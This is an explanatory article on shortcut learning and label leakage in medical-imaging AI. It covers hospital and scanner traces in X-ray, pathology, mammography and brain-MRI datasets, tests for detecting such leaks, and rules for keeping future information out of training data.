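In the balanced set, the hospital trace was present but did little harm. The images came from the same two hospitals, so the network could presumably still tell which hospital each image came from. But the hospital no longer predicted pneumonia, and the model scored almost the same on images from those hospitals (0.739) as on images from elsewhere (0.732).

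Training and using a model at a single hospital may not avoid the problem. Zech and colleagues tested a network on portable X-rays from Mount Sinai, and it correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

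### Hip fractures and the scanner model

Zech and colleagues showed that a network could recognise the hospital and that it scored higher when the hospital helped predict the label. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* examined how much of a model's performance would remain if such clues were no longer predictive.

Researchers collected 23,557 usable hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They tried to predict 20 things from each image: whether there was a fracture, five facts about the patient (such as age or a recent fall) and 14 facts about the hospital's procedures (such as the scanner, the department or the date). All 20 could be predicted better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority and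 0.78 for the fracture. A model given the 14 procedural facts and no image predicted fractures better, with an AUC of 0.89.

They then kept the fracture model the same and changed only the test patients. For each of the 207 test X-rays with a fracture, they picked a comparison X-ray without one, at first at random and then so that the pair had more and more in common.

| How the researchers chose the comparison X-rays | AUC for fracture |
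|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient facts similar | 0.67 |
| All patient facts and hospital procedures similar | 0.53 |

When patients with fractures were compared with patients of the same age, symptoms and scanner, the model's performance was indistinguishable from chance (confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59; the abstract gives 0.52). Matching doesn't remove the fractures from the images, so a model that detected them should have kept most of its performance. Matching on age and sex alone did not expose the problem, which is worrying because public datasets often include only those details.

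This was a weak model, though, and its design almost guaranteed the result. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced the output to ten numbers that captured the largest differences between images. Those differences were largely between scanners. Which model of scanner took the X-ray was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers, so the fracture model had little other information to use. The researchers say they wanted to train and compare many models quickly, not to build the best one.

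They also repeated the test on a stronger model, which Gale and colleagues had trained on X-rays from emergency patients in Adelaide. The model located the hip joint, then analysed that area at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparison patients. This was an easier test, because the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on and those variables had weaker links to fracture. Even so, the AUC of 0.99 on matched patients means the model very probably relies on the appearance of the bone.

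The results from the two models suggest that a model is most likely to use a shortcut when the disease is hard to see, either because it is subtle or because the developer has shrunk the image until the disease is no longer visible. Zech and colleagues suspected that this had happened with their own images, which they had reduced to 224 × 224 pixels.

### Tissue slides and the site-preserving split

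The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides of tumours, along with genetic and clinical data. Many hospitals and tissue banks contributed, and each prepared its own tissue. Researchers have trained neural networks on TCGA to predict mutations, survival and much else from the slides, often without testing them on any other data.

Howard and colleagues studied more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. For each type, they trained a network to identify which site had submitted a slide, and the average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. Real differences between the patients could explain part of this, so they also trained a model to predict the site from clinical facts such as age, ancestry and tumour stage. Its average AUC was only 0.623, which indicates that the network relied mostly on how the sites had prepared and scanned the slides. Standard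 methods for evening out the colours lowered the network's AUC only modestly, and the average stayed above 0.85 for every cancer.

What researchers want to predict also varies between sites. Tumour stage differed between sites in all six cancers. Site traces in the images could therefore leak the label, and an ordinary random split would hide the leak, as at hospital A.

Howard and colleagues proposed a *site-preserving split*. They divided the sites into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third, and repeated this until each group had been the test set once. The model was therefore never tested on slides from a site it had been trained on. A careless division could put most of the positive cases in one group. Suppose six sites contributed 100 slides each, of which 25, 20, 15, 15, 10 and 5 have a certain mutation. Pairing the sites in that order gives groups with 45, 30 and 15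 cases. Pairing 25 with 5, 20 with 10 and 15 with 15 gives 30 cases in each. With many sites of different sizes, nobody can find the best arrangement by eye, so the researchers used quadratic programming, a standard optimisation method, which found a perfectly even arrangement for 32 of the 58 features they wanted to predict.

They then predicted each of the 58 features with an ordinary split and with a site-preserving one, and the AUC was on average 0.069 lower with the second. Of the 56 features that a model could predict under the ordinary split, 51 had a lower score under the site-preserving split, and 20 could no longer be predicted. The AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.507 for the patient's genetic ancestry in breast cancer, and from 0.733 to 0.470 for a mutation in the gene RHOA in head and neck cancer.

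But many of the predictions barely changed. In breast cancer, the models could still predict whether a tumour had oestrogen and progesterone receptors and which of two common tissue types it belonged to. They could also still predict the grade of kidney tumours and, in bowel cancer, BRAF mutations and a genetic fault called microsatellite instability. The slides for these predictions had the same strong traces as the others. The predictions of receptors, tissue type and grade probably still worked because tumours that differ in these ways also look different under the microscope.

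This contrast also helps answer an objection to the method. As in any external test, unfamiliar stains and scanners could lower the score of a model that had never used a shortcut. Howard and colleagues accept that the cause of the declines is debatable. But unfamiliar stains should also have hurt the predictions of receptors and grade, which hardly got worse. The objection is stronger for faint signals, which a change of stain might easily obscure.

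Some scores fell well below 0.5, although a model that had only lost its clue would be expected to score about 0.5. For fusions of the gene ALK in one type of lung cancer, the AUC fell from 0.678 to 0.404. This could happen if the model had learned to associate a certain stain with the fusion and that association was reversed at the new sites. Chance could explain the low scores equally well, because some of these genetic changes are rare and a few patients can change the score a lot.

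The researchers tested whether a model was inferring ancestry from the hospital site, using breast cancer slides from the University of Chicago, the only site where most patients had African ancestry. They expected a model trained on slides from this site to misclassify the European patients there as having African ancestry. It did so more often than a model trained only on other sites, but the test had only 20 patients, three of them with European ancestry.

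### Large pretrained pathology models

Most developers of pathology software now start from a *foundation model*, a large network already trained on a huge number of unlabelled images, instead of training a network from scratch. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar images get similar numbers. The developer then trains a small classifier on the embeddings, which takes far fewer labelled cases than training a whole network. If the embeddings encode which hospital an image came from, every classifier built on them receives that information too.

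A model trained on slides from many laboratories may still learn to recognise each laboratory's stain, because training rewards it for capturing whatever recurs in the images. Even a network without medical training can pick up these traces. *Biased data, biased AI* reports 70% accuracy in identifying the site of a TCGA slide from the output of a network trained on non-medical pictures, although more than 140 institutions had contributed slides.

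de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten foundation models. They took 2,000 small image patches from TCGA, covering five types of cancer and five centres. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings named the centre with an accuracy of 93% to 99%. It was less accurate for the type of cancer, at 69% to 83%, though some patches may not contain enough information to identify it.

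They also proposed a "robustness index". For each patch, they looked at the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and counted how many showed the same cancer and how many came from the same centre. The index is the first total divided by the second. If 30 of the 50 neighbours share the cancer and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

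Even if a patch's centre can be recovered from the image, the diagnosis may not depend on it. De Jong and colleagues therefore looked at patches that a classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer. The classifier labelled each patch from its nearest neighbours, so they could see which neighbours had caused each error. With five centres, about a fifth of those neighbours should have come from the patch's own centre if the centre didn't matter. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

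In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) turned this work into a public benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. They tested 20 foundation models and found that all of them lacked robustness, to widely varying degrees. The less robust models also made more serious mistakes in later tasks. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes one case in which a model classified clearly malignant tissue as healthy because the hospital it came from had previously sent almost only healthy samples.

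PathoROB uses a different version of the index, which runs from 0 to 1. It excludes neighbours that share both the cancer and the centre, since either could explain why they are close. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the PathoROB preprint reported scores from 0.463 to 0.877. These scores can't be compared with the 1.2 for Virchow2 above.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a weakness in the newer index. On Camelyon, a set of slides of lymph nodes with and without breast cancer, most patches have no informative neighbours close enough to count. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of patches affected the score. They replaced it with a margin that every patch has:

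margin = (C − B) / (C + B)

Here B is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same tissue class from another centre, and C is the average distance to the five nearest patches with a different tissue class from the same centre. The margin is positive if sharing a tissue class brings patches closer together than sharing a centre does. A margin of 0.20 means that C is 1.5 times as large as B.

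Embeddings from all 20 pathology models tested on Camelyon predicted both the centre, with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00, and whether a patch showed a tumour, with 0.93 to 0.99. But the models differed greatly in which of the two dominated. The median margin was positive for 13 models and negative for seven, ranging from 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH to −0.44 for Hibou-L. Even Virchow2 had a margin of zero or less for 12.9% of patches, compared with 99.3% for Hibou-L. DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs and included for comparison, had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models.

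Grisi and colleagues tested whether this affects predictions by training simple classifiers on embeddings while gradually strengthening the link between centre and tissue class in the training data. Models with higher margins lost less performance. The rank correlation between margin and performance was 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on two other datasets when the test patches came from the same centres as the training data. It was weaker on patches from new centres, at 0.64 to 0.85, probably because other differences between centres also matter there.

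A similar test used 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres and four models that process whole slides. Averaged over all strengths of the link, Prov-GigaPath lost 24.5% of its above-chance performance on the familiar centres and TITAN lost 18.9%, but PRISM lost only 7.8% and MOOZY 6.5%. On outside data, MOOZY gained 4.8%. The centre could also be predicted almost perfectly from MOOZY's embeddings, so this is another example of a strong trace that did little damage. But these experiments create the link on purpose, so they measure how easily a model can be misled, not how often this happens in hospitals.

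A milder test gave more favourable results. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Three foundation models, UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, gave encouraging results, especially when the training data included a few slides with different stains. TITAN did poorly with the prostate biopsies, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A model may tolerate a new stain and still rely on stain if it correlates with the diagnosis in the training data.

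*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that additional training raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the benchmark's authors work, developers of new models have begun to publish PathoROB scores alongside accuracy.

### Mammograms from different collections

Radiology has no well-known equivalent of PathoROB, and it is less clear than in pathology how strongly large pretrained models encode the hospital an image came from. The closest recent evidence comes from mammography. According to Toufah and colleagues' summary of a preprint's abstract, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of three collections a mammogram came from. It separated them almost perfectly, even though all the images had been preprocessed identically. The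 collections included CBIS-DDSM, which consists of scanned film, and CMMD, a Chinese database, so the differences in equipment and patients were unusually large.

The same preprint reports that screening performance fell when the researchers added cancer cases from outside sources to the training data. Pooling of the kind that spoiled the KDD Cup data could explain this, because the model may have learned to recognise an image's source, which doesn't help it detect cancer in new screening patients.

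## Tests for labels that can be read from the collection process

A developer can assume that a network is able to recognise scanners and hospitals. Four tests help to show whether a record's source predicts the label in a particular dataset, and whether the finished model relies on that source. The first needs only the files and takes minutes, so a team should run it before training anything. The last can require training the model more than a hundred times.

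| Test | What goes in | What should raise alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Train on non-diagnostic inputs | File properties, record numbers, site names | An AUC clearly above 0.50 |
| Compare patients within each scanner | The model's scores and a record of the scanner | A much lower AUC within scanners than overall |
| Match the patients or change the hospital | Test patients who are alike in source and background, or who come from elsewhere | A large drop in performance |
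| Vary the trace | Many versions of the model that encode the source more or less strongly | Errors that change with the strength of the encoding |

### Training on everything except the disease

The first test trains a simple classifier to predict diagnostic labels using only inputs that shouldn't reveal the diagnosis, such as the dimensions of an image file. The team then measures how well it predicts the labels of new patients from the same dataset. A held-out test like this can't expose a shortcut in a finished model, but it works well for finding out whether this dataset contains the leak.

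Toufah and colleagues ran such tests on six public mammography datasets. They used five "controls", each of which sees one kind of information:

- *Geometry*: the image's width, height, number of pixels and aspect ratio.
- *Texture*: four measures of sharpness and contrast, after resizing every image to the same dimensions.
- *Batch*: the part of the dataset that a record belongs to.
- *Identifier order*: the numeric part of the patient's identifier.
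- *Covariate*: one fact about the patient, such as age.

If any of the first four controls reaches an AUC of 0.60, the team stops and investigates the dataset before training a model. The covariate control never stops a study, because age can be a genuine predictor of cancer. All controls use the same standard classifier with default settings, so nobody can accuse the team of adjusting it until a dataset failed.

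The threshold is 0.60 rather than 0.50 because even a useless input rarely scores exactly 0.50 on a limited number of patients. In the smallest dataset, INbreast, the geometry control's AUC varied between random splits with a standard deviation of 0.022, so 0.60 is more than four standard deviations above chance. The exact value is still a convention. Of the 24 results that could stop a study, 14 fail at 0.60; 16 would fail at 0.55 and 10 at 0.70. The two worst datasets fail at every threshold the team tried, up to 0.75.

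### Image size in the KAU-BCMD mammograms

KAU-BCMD, a mammogram collection from King Abdulaziz University, sorts its images into folders by BI-RADS category, a radiologist's rating of how suspicious an image looks. Category 1 means nothing looks suspicious, and categories 4 and 5 mean cancer is a real possibility. In the team's own copy, the geometry control separated category 1 from categories 4 and 5 with an AUC of 1.0000. The 1,865 category 1 images came in only three sizes, and none of the 126 suspicious images had any of those sizes. Both groups show whole breasts, so cropping to the tumour does not explain the difference in size.

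In a public archive of the same dataset, the AUC was 0.979. A single patient accounts for the difference. Her four suspicious (category 4) images are 1,282 pixels wide, while the other category 4 images are 1,267 pixels wide and one group of normal images is 1,284. Whenever she was in the test set, the classifier had not been trained on any image 1,282 pixels wide, and it ranked hers with the normal ones. A lookup of exact sizes would have scored 1.0000 there too.

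The team then tried three ways to repair the data.

| Remedy | Control | AUC, team's copy | AUC, public archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Geometry | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| Resize every image to 224 × 224 pixels | Texture | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Make the short sides equal, then resize | Texture | 0.930 | 0.853 |
| Keep only images below 0.5 megapixels | Both | 1.000 | 0.980 |

Resizing makes the dimensions equal, but most of the normal images had about 10 megapixels and so lost more detail than the small images, which also kept the marks of their earlier compression. Toufah and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. The last remedy failed because the dataset has no normal images that match the suspicious ones. In the team's copy, the smallest normal images had 0.48 megapixels and the category 4 images had 0.27. In the public archive, only 100 images from 28 patients remained after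 this step.

The team originally wanted to use KAU-BCMD to compare quantum and classical machine learning. They expected that, without the check, every model would have scored close to 1.0. Those scores would have been reproducible but uninformative about either kind of model.

### Record numbers in the Chinese database

The Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD) passed the geometry control with an AUC of exactly 0.50, because all 5,202 of its images have the same dimensions. It failed the texture control with an AUC of 0.628, so the team looked at how the dataset was put together. It has two parts, and each patient's identifier begins with D1 or D2. The table counts breasts, since a patient may have a different diagnosis on each side.

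| | D1 | D2 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 563 | 753 | 1,316 |
| Benign | 544 | 12 | 556 |
| Share malignant | 51% | 98% | 70% |

Predicting "malignant" for every case in D2 and "benign" for every other case gives a sensitivity of 753/1,316, or 0.572, and a specificity of 544/556, or 0.978. The AUC of a yes/no signal is the mean of these two values, (0.572 + 0.978)/2 = 0.775, which is the figure the team reports. CMMD's creators described the two parts openly, but pooling them still leaks the label.

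The obvious solution was to use only D1, where the two diagnoses are almost equally common. D1 passed the geometry control at 0.500 and narrowly passed the texture control at 0.581. The test set had only 168 malignant and 163 benign breasts, so an AUC of 0.58 has a margin of error of about 0.06.

The team later added the identifier-order control, and D1 failed it with an AUC of 0.993. The patients' numbers ran in long stretches with the same diagnosis, so a classifier could predict the diagnosis by learning where each stretch begins and ends. When the breasts are sorted by number and divided into ten equal groups, the malignant shares are 54%, 36%, 89%, 43%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 88%, 100% and 98%.

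D1 had passed every control in the original plan, but a pass rules out only the leaks that somebody thought to test for, and only as far as one simple classifier could detect them.

It is less clear how much the record number matters for a model that sees only images, because the pixels don't contain it. It could still matter if it correlates with something visible, as it might if the hospital recorded different ranges of numbers in different years or on different machines. Toufah and colleagues did not check this. One way to check would be to predict the number range from the images of benign cases alone, as the KDD Cup winners did with their harmless candidates. The texture score of 0.581 suggests that any visible trace is weak, at least in sharpness and contrast. The record number is a much more direct danger to anyone who feeds the whole patient table to a model or splits the data by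 record order.

### When the verdict depends on the statistic

CBIS-DDSM, the scanned-film collection, is harder to judge. The geometry control failed on random splits of the whole dataset, with an average AUC of 0.654 over 20 splits. CBIS-DDSM also has separate official training and test sets for masses and for calcifications (small deposits of calcium). The control passed on both, with AUCs of 0.588 for masses and 0.563 for calcifications, though the calcification result rests on only 37 test images. With the two kinds combined, it failed again, with an AUC of 0.618.

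The team fixed the threshold and the 20 splits in advance but, as it acknowledges, decided to apply the threshold to the average only after seeing the results. The average is the more stable figure, and all the random splits scored above 0.60, so image size is very probably related to the diagnosis in this dataset. This relationship need not be a leak, because the films were cropped to the breast and image size may partly reflect breast size. It seems fairer to treat the result as a reason to investigate than as a defect in CBIS-DDSM.

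The other three datasets passed, but the team ran few controls on them. INbreast scored 0.486 and VinDr-Mammo 0.573 on geometry alone, though the team had only about 60% of VinDr-Mammo's images. M-SYNTH, a set of simulated images, passed two controls.

All of this comes from a preprint by one team at Qanary, a company that develops mammography screening software and has applied for a patent on a related way of checking inputs. The team registered its plan in an internal document rather than a public registry, and can no longer supply the scripts behind some of its first results. The main findings require little trust, though, because anyone with the public files can check the image sizes in KAU-BCMD and count the diagnoses in CMMD. The preprint does not report how much a cancer model gains from these leaks.

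### Brain scans with one source for each class

Two audits of brain tumour scans come closer to answering that question. Many researchers train models on a public collection of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans that combines three older datasets, Figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H. Each scan shows one of three types of tumour or no tumour, and published accuracies often exceed 98%.

In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) gave a classifier only the dimensions, file size and compression settings of each brain image. The classifier detected tumours with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so for a yes/no prediction it equals the AUC. On the same test images, ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 0.967, and the best of nine networks scored 0.989.

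A second audit traced the clue to the datasets the images came from. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, 2026) identified these sources by comparing the images with the originals. Br35H supplied 391 of the 400 test images without a tumour, but only 96 of the 1,200 with one. By the formula for a yes/no signal, predicting the label only from whether an image came from Br35H gives an AUC of 0.95.

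These figures measure how much the source reveals about the label, but they don't prove that the networks used the source. A network receives only the resized pixels, not the file size or the compression settings. Vangala and colleagues describe the match between the file classifier and ResNet-50 as one of information, not of mechanism. Still, a score of 0.967 on this collection is poor evidence that a network can recognise tumours, since a model that recognised only the source could score about as well.

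Removing near-duplicate images, the usual clean-up, would not have revealed the link between source and label. Vangala and colleagues found that 460 of the 1,600 test images had a near-copy in the training data. When they removed these images, the nine networks' balanced accuracy rose slightly, by 0.009 on average. A team that saw such stable scores might wrongly conclude that the dataset was sound.

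Vangala and colleagues also ran the file classifier on a collection of children's chest X-rays, which they had included as a comparison. It scored 0.992 when trained and tested on different parts of the official training set, but 0.496 on the official test set. The file properties predicted the label in the training images but not in the test images. A team should run both checks, because a high score within the training data suggests that a network could learn the shortcut, and a high score on the test data suggests that testing would not reveal it.

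### Comparing patients from the same scanner

The next test computes the trained model's AUC separately for each scanner. The team can average these AUCs, weighting each by the number of pairs its scanner contributes, where a pair is one patient with cancer and one without.

In the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, scanner X contributes 80 × 90 = 7,200 pairs, and the other scanners, treated as one group, contribute 20 × 810 = 16,200. The average leaves out the other 74% of pairs, in which only one of the two patients was scanned on X, so a model that uses only the scanner's identity scores 0.50 instead of 0.85.

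An AUC that is lower within scanners than overall suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one. Doctors may send patients to scanner X because their tumours are large and easy to see. A sound model would then give those patients high scores because of the tumour. The patients without cancer on scanner X also had something that worried a doctor, so they are harder to tell apart from the cancer patients than the average healthy person is. Both effects can produce the gap even if the model ignores the scanner.

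A model can pass this test and still rely on the scanner. Suppose it adds the same amount to the score of every patient on scanner X. The ranking of patients within each scanner stays the same, so the AUC within each scanner does too. But if the hospital recalls everyone above a fixed score, it will recall more healthy patients from scanner X. The team should therefore also compare false positive rates between scanners.

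Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, found a similar pattern with groups of patients instead of scanners. They studied chest X-ray models on two large American collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The AUC was similar for patients of different races. But when they set one threshold for everyone, chosen to give an overall false positive rate of 20%, the rate for Black patients was about 25% for the label "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR. A false positive for this label means that the model classifies a sick patient as healthy.

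Small groups make the test less precise. The invented hospital has only 20 patients with cancer outside scanner X, so an AUC of 0.70 in that group has a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. The test also depends on what the hospital recorded. Grouping by machine won't reveal a leak that comes from a special preset or a software update on the same machine.

The brain scans show what the test can add, with the original dataset taking the place of the scanner. One of Asare's models, EfficientNetV2-M, had an accuracy of 95.6% on the test set and recognised all 400 images without a tumour. It made 38 mistakes on the 487 images from Br35H. These must all have been among the 96 tumour images from that source, so the model got 40% of those tumour images wrong. It made only one mistake on the 305 images from Figshare, all of which show tumours.

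This is what one would expect from a model that associates Br35H with healthy brains, but that association can be only part of the explanation. Judging by the published scores, the model called about 23 tumour images healthy in the whole test set. In at least 15 of the 38 mistakes, it must therefore have confused one type of tumour with another, and some of these may be errors in the labels. Asare found ten pairs of near-identical images in the collection with contradictory labels.

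### Matched patients and outside hospitals

A matched test controls for several variables at once, whereas comparing patients within a scanner controls only for the scanner. In the hip fracture study, the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.53 when the comparison patients had similar backgrounds and hospital procedures.

When exact matches are hard to find, a team can instead choose test patients so that the disease is equally common in each source. At the invented hospital, it could keep 10 patients with cancer and 90 without from scanner X, and 20 with cancer and 180 without from the other scanners. Prevalence is then 10% in both groups and the scanner rule scores 0.50, but only 30 of the 100 cancers remain in the test. Drawing the same patients more than once can make the test set larger, but it adds no new information.

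Glocker and colleagues used repeated draws of this kind to give the racial groups in their test data similar ages and similar rates of disease. Most of the differences in false positives for "no finding" then disappeared, which suggests that they came from the mix of patients rather than the models. But for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the models still found fewer of the true cases and raised fewer false alarms in Black patients.

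Matching can't adjust for anything that nobody recorded. Matching on too much is also a risk. If a team matches patients on how strongly their doctors suspected cancer, the test patients with cancer will have seemed no more likely to have it than the healthy ones, and the test is harder than the model's task would be in practice.

Before a test at an external site, the team should make sure that the data really are external. Some researchers have trained on the combined brain collection and then used SARTAJ as an independent test, although SARTAJ is one of the collection's three source datasets. Vangala and colleagues found that 83% of SARTAJ's images were already in the collection. Asare had the same problem with BDNeuro-MRI, a dataset of 5,941 images whose publishers say it came from a hospital in Bangladesh. Near-copies of 72% of its images were in the combined collection.

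Asare removed the copies and tested six models on the 1,675 external images that remained. Accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%, compared with 94.5% to 95.6% on the original test set. The accuracy of ViT-L/16, which was pretrained on everyday photographs, barely changed. MedSigLIP-448, which was pretrained on medical images, fell from 95.4% to 77.6% and classified 22% of the tumour images as healthy.

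All six models were trained on the same images, in which source and diagnosis were linked, so training on such data does not always make a model perform badly. Results on the original test did not show which models would do badly later. MedSigLIP-448 may have done so badly because it relied on the source of the images, but unfamiliar scanners or patients could also explain the drop.

### Does the model use what it encodes?

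The tests so far use a model's scores. Another approach is to check inside the network for traces of the scanner, usually with a *linear probe*, one of the methods that *SHORTKIT-ML* brings together. The team freezes the trained network, replaces its final layer (which turns the network's internal numbers into a diagnosis) and trains the new layer to predict the scanner. If the new layer succeeds, the network encodes the scanner.

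That doesn't mean the diagnosis depends on it. Suppose the network sums up each image in two numbers, *t* for the evidence of a tumour and *s* for the appearance of the scanner, and the final layer computes

score = *t* + *w* × *s*

A probe can recover the scanner signal *s* perfectly whatever its weight *w*, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the scanner has no effect on the diagnosis (*w* = 0) or may determine it (large *w*). Real networks have hundreds or thousands of such signals, but the same problem arises because the probe replaces the part of the network that determines which ones affect the diagnosis.

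Glocker and colleagues showed that a successful probe is weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise the probed attribute. They used probes to predict patients' race from networks trained to find disease in CheXpert, with AUCs between 0.78 and 0.80. The probes did about as well (0.77 to 0.79) on a network trained only on everyday photographs, and even an untrained network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. The X-rays contained information about race, and almost any way of processing them preserved some of it.

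A failed probe is more informative than a successful one, because a model can't use information it doesn't encode. But probes for the scanner or hospital nearly always succeed, so this will seldom help.

Asare tested more directly whether the models used the background, by blacking out parts of the images. When he blacked out everything except the brain, the models' accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. When he blacked out only the brain, accuracy fell to between 26% and 40%, where guessing would give 25%. The models apparently made little use of the background, though they could have. New classifiers that he trained on backgrounds alone, using the features of pretrained networks, identified the right class in 84% to 89% of images.

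This rules out only the use of traces in the background. The noise, sharpness and compression of the brain region also depend on the image's source, and the models may still have used those. Probes on the models' internal features correctly identified whether a tumour image came from Figshare or SARTAJ in 82% to 86% of cases, compared with 71% for always guessing the more common source.

The same experiment shows that heat maps, which many developers use to see which parts of an image influence a model, can exaggerate how much the model relies on the edges of a scan. For DINOv2-L, one of the six models, a common type of heat map placed 42% of its emphasis in the outer border of the image, but removing the whole background lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

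### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, proposed a test that varies how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checks whether its errors change. They applied it mainly to age, a difficult case because age is a risk factor for many diseases and using it may be legitimate. They therefore counted the use of age as a shortcut only if it made the model less fair without making it much more accurate.

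The method adds a second output to an ordinary disease model, which predicts the patient's age using the same network. During training, the researchers multiply the gradient from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushes the shared network to encode age more strongly, a negative factor pushes it to encode age less, and a factor of zero leaves the original disease model. Brown and colleagues trained five models with each of 25 factors, for a total of 125.

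For each model, they measured how accurately a probe could predict age from the frozen network and how much the model's true and false positive rates varied with age. If these two measures rise and fall together across the models, the encoding of age probably contributes to the unequal errors.

They tried this on models that detect pleural effusion in chest X-rays. They also dropped some training patients to strengthen the link between age and disease in one dataset and remove it in another.

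| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased on purpose | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | About zero | 0.12 (not significant) |

The correlations are negative because the researchers measured how strongly models encoded age by the probe's error in years, so a larger error means weaker encoding. In the biased dataset, models that encoded age more weakly had clearly more equal error rates. In the balanced dataset, the strength of encoding made no detectable difference to how equal the error rates were.

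The comparison between datasets also supports Glocker and colleagues' argument about probes, because a probe gave similar results for nearly fair and very unfair models. Brown and colleagues selected models from which a probe could predict age equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

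In a test on enlarged hearts, the models' errors depended on how strongly they encoded race, and some of the fairer versions performed as well as the original. In a test of a skin model, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model encoded age strongly and missed more cases of acne in older patients. But the correlation between age encoding and unfairness was only −0.18 and not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the unfairness.

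That conclusion seems a little too firm. The correlation of −0.18 misses the usual cutoff for significance, but it is almost as large as the −0.22 (p = 0.02) that Brown and colleagues counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data. They themselves say that the test only detects whether a shortcut is present and does not measure the size of its effect.

A team could adapt the method to scanners by making the second output predict the machine and comparing error rates between machines. The team would need the training data and enough computing power to train the model many times, so a hospital that buys finished software could not run the test itself. Scanner traces may also be harder to suppress than age. In the tissue slide study, a network could still recognise the hospital after the researchers had evened out the colours. The method needs models that range from weak to strong encoding,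 so it would not work if every version still identified the scanner almost perfectly.

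## First criterion: known in time and not a result of the outcome

A test can show that a scanner, a hospital or a record number predicts the label, but not whether a model should be allowed to use that information. The oldest way to decide is by timing, which allows an input if the deployed model would have it at prediction time, with the same value as in the training data, and if the outcome did not influence it.

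Rosset and colleagues give an example of an input that fails this criterion. A model may find that people who miss many days of work are likely to be sick. The pattern is real, but the illness caused the absences, and the person has not yet missed those days when a prediction would be useful.

### The rule in formal terms

The best-known general account is *Leakage in data mining* (2012), by Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and Stitelman. They define leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". This definition does not specify what is legitimate. Rosset and colleagues had already given a precise answer for timing in their article on the two medical contests.

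Suppose a model uses inputs *x*ᵢ at time *t*ᵢ to predict the outcome *y*ᵢ of case *i*, and the outcome is settled only later, at *t*ᵢ + Δ*t*. The training data comply with the rule if every value in *x*ᵢ had been observed by *t*ᵢ and no later event has changed it. Later events include the outcome itself and routine database updates. Rosset and colleagues say that following this rule guarantees there is no leakage, but that this is often hard to do when databases change constantly.

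A team at IBM ran into this difficulty when predicting which companies would buy a given product. They used what IBM knew about each company up to a fixed date, such as the end of 2006, to predict purchases in the following year. Adding text from the companies' websites seemed to improve the predictions a lot, but the team had only the current versions of the sites. Some sites mentioned IBM products such as Websphere, probably because the company had already bought them. The team deleted the product names by hand, but subtler traces of a purchase could have remained.

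Kaufman and colleagues argue that developers can avoid leakage by managing their data and then keeping a "learn-predict separation". In practice, developers record when each value became available and build training examples only from values the model could have had when making its prediction.

Dates alone are not enough if the software combines records before it filters them. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which deals with predicting students' results from their activity on a learning website, therefore makes the order of the steps part of the rule:

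*x*ᵢ(*t*) = φ(*R*ᵢ(≤ *t*))

Here *R*ᵢ(≤ *t*) is the set of student *i*'s records dated no later than *t*, and φ is a fixed procedure that turns records into inputs. The software must remove the later records before it counts, averages or joins anything.

In an invented example, two students each log in five times a week for four weeks. One then drops out, and the other continues at the same rate to the end of the 12-week term. At the end of week 4, their login counts are the same. But if the software first calculates each student's weekly average over the whole term, the dropout's average is 1.7 and the other student's is 5. Deleting the records from weeks 5 to 12 afterwards doesn't help, because the averages already reflect who dropped out.

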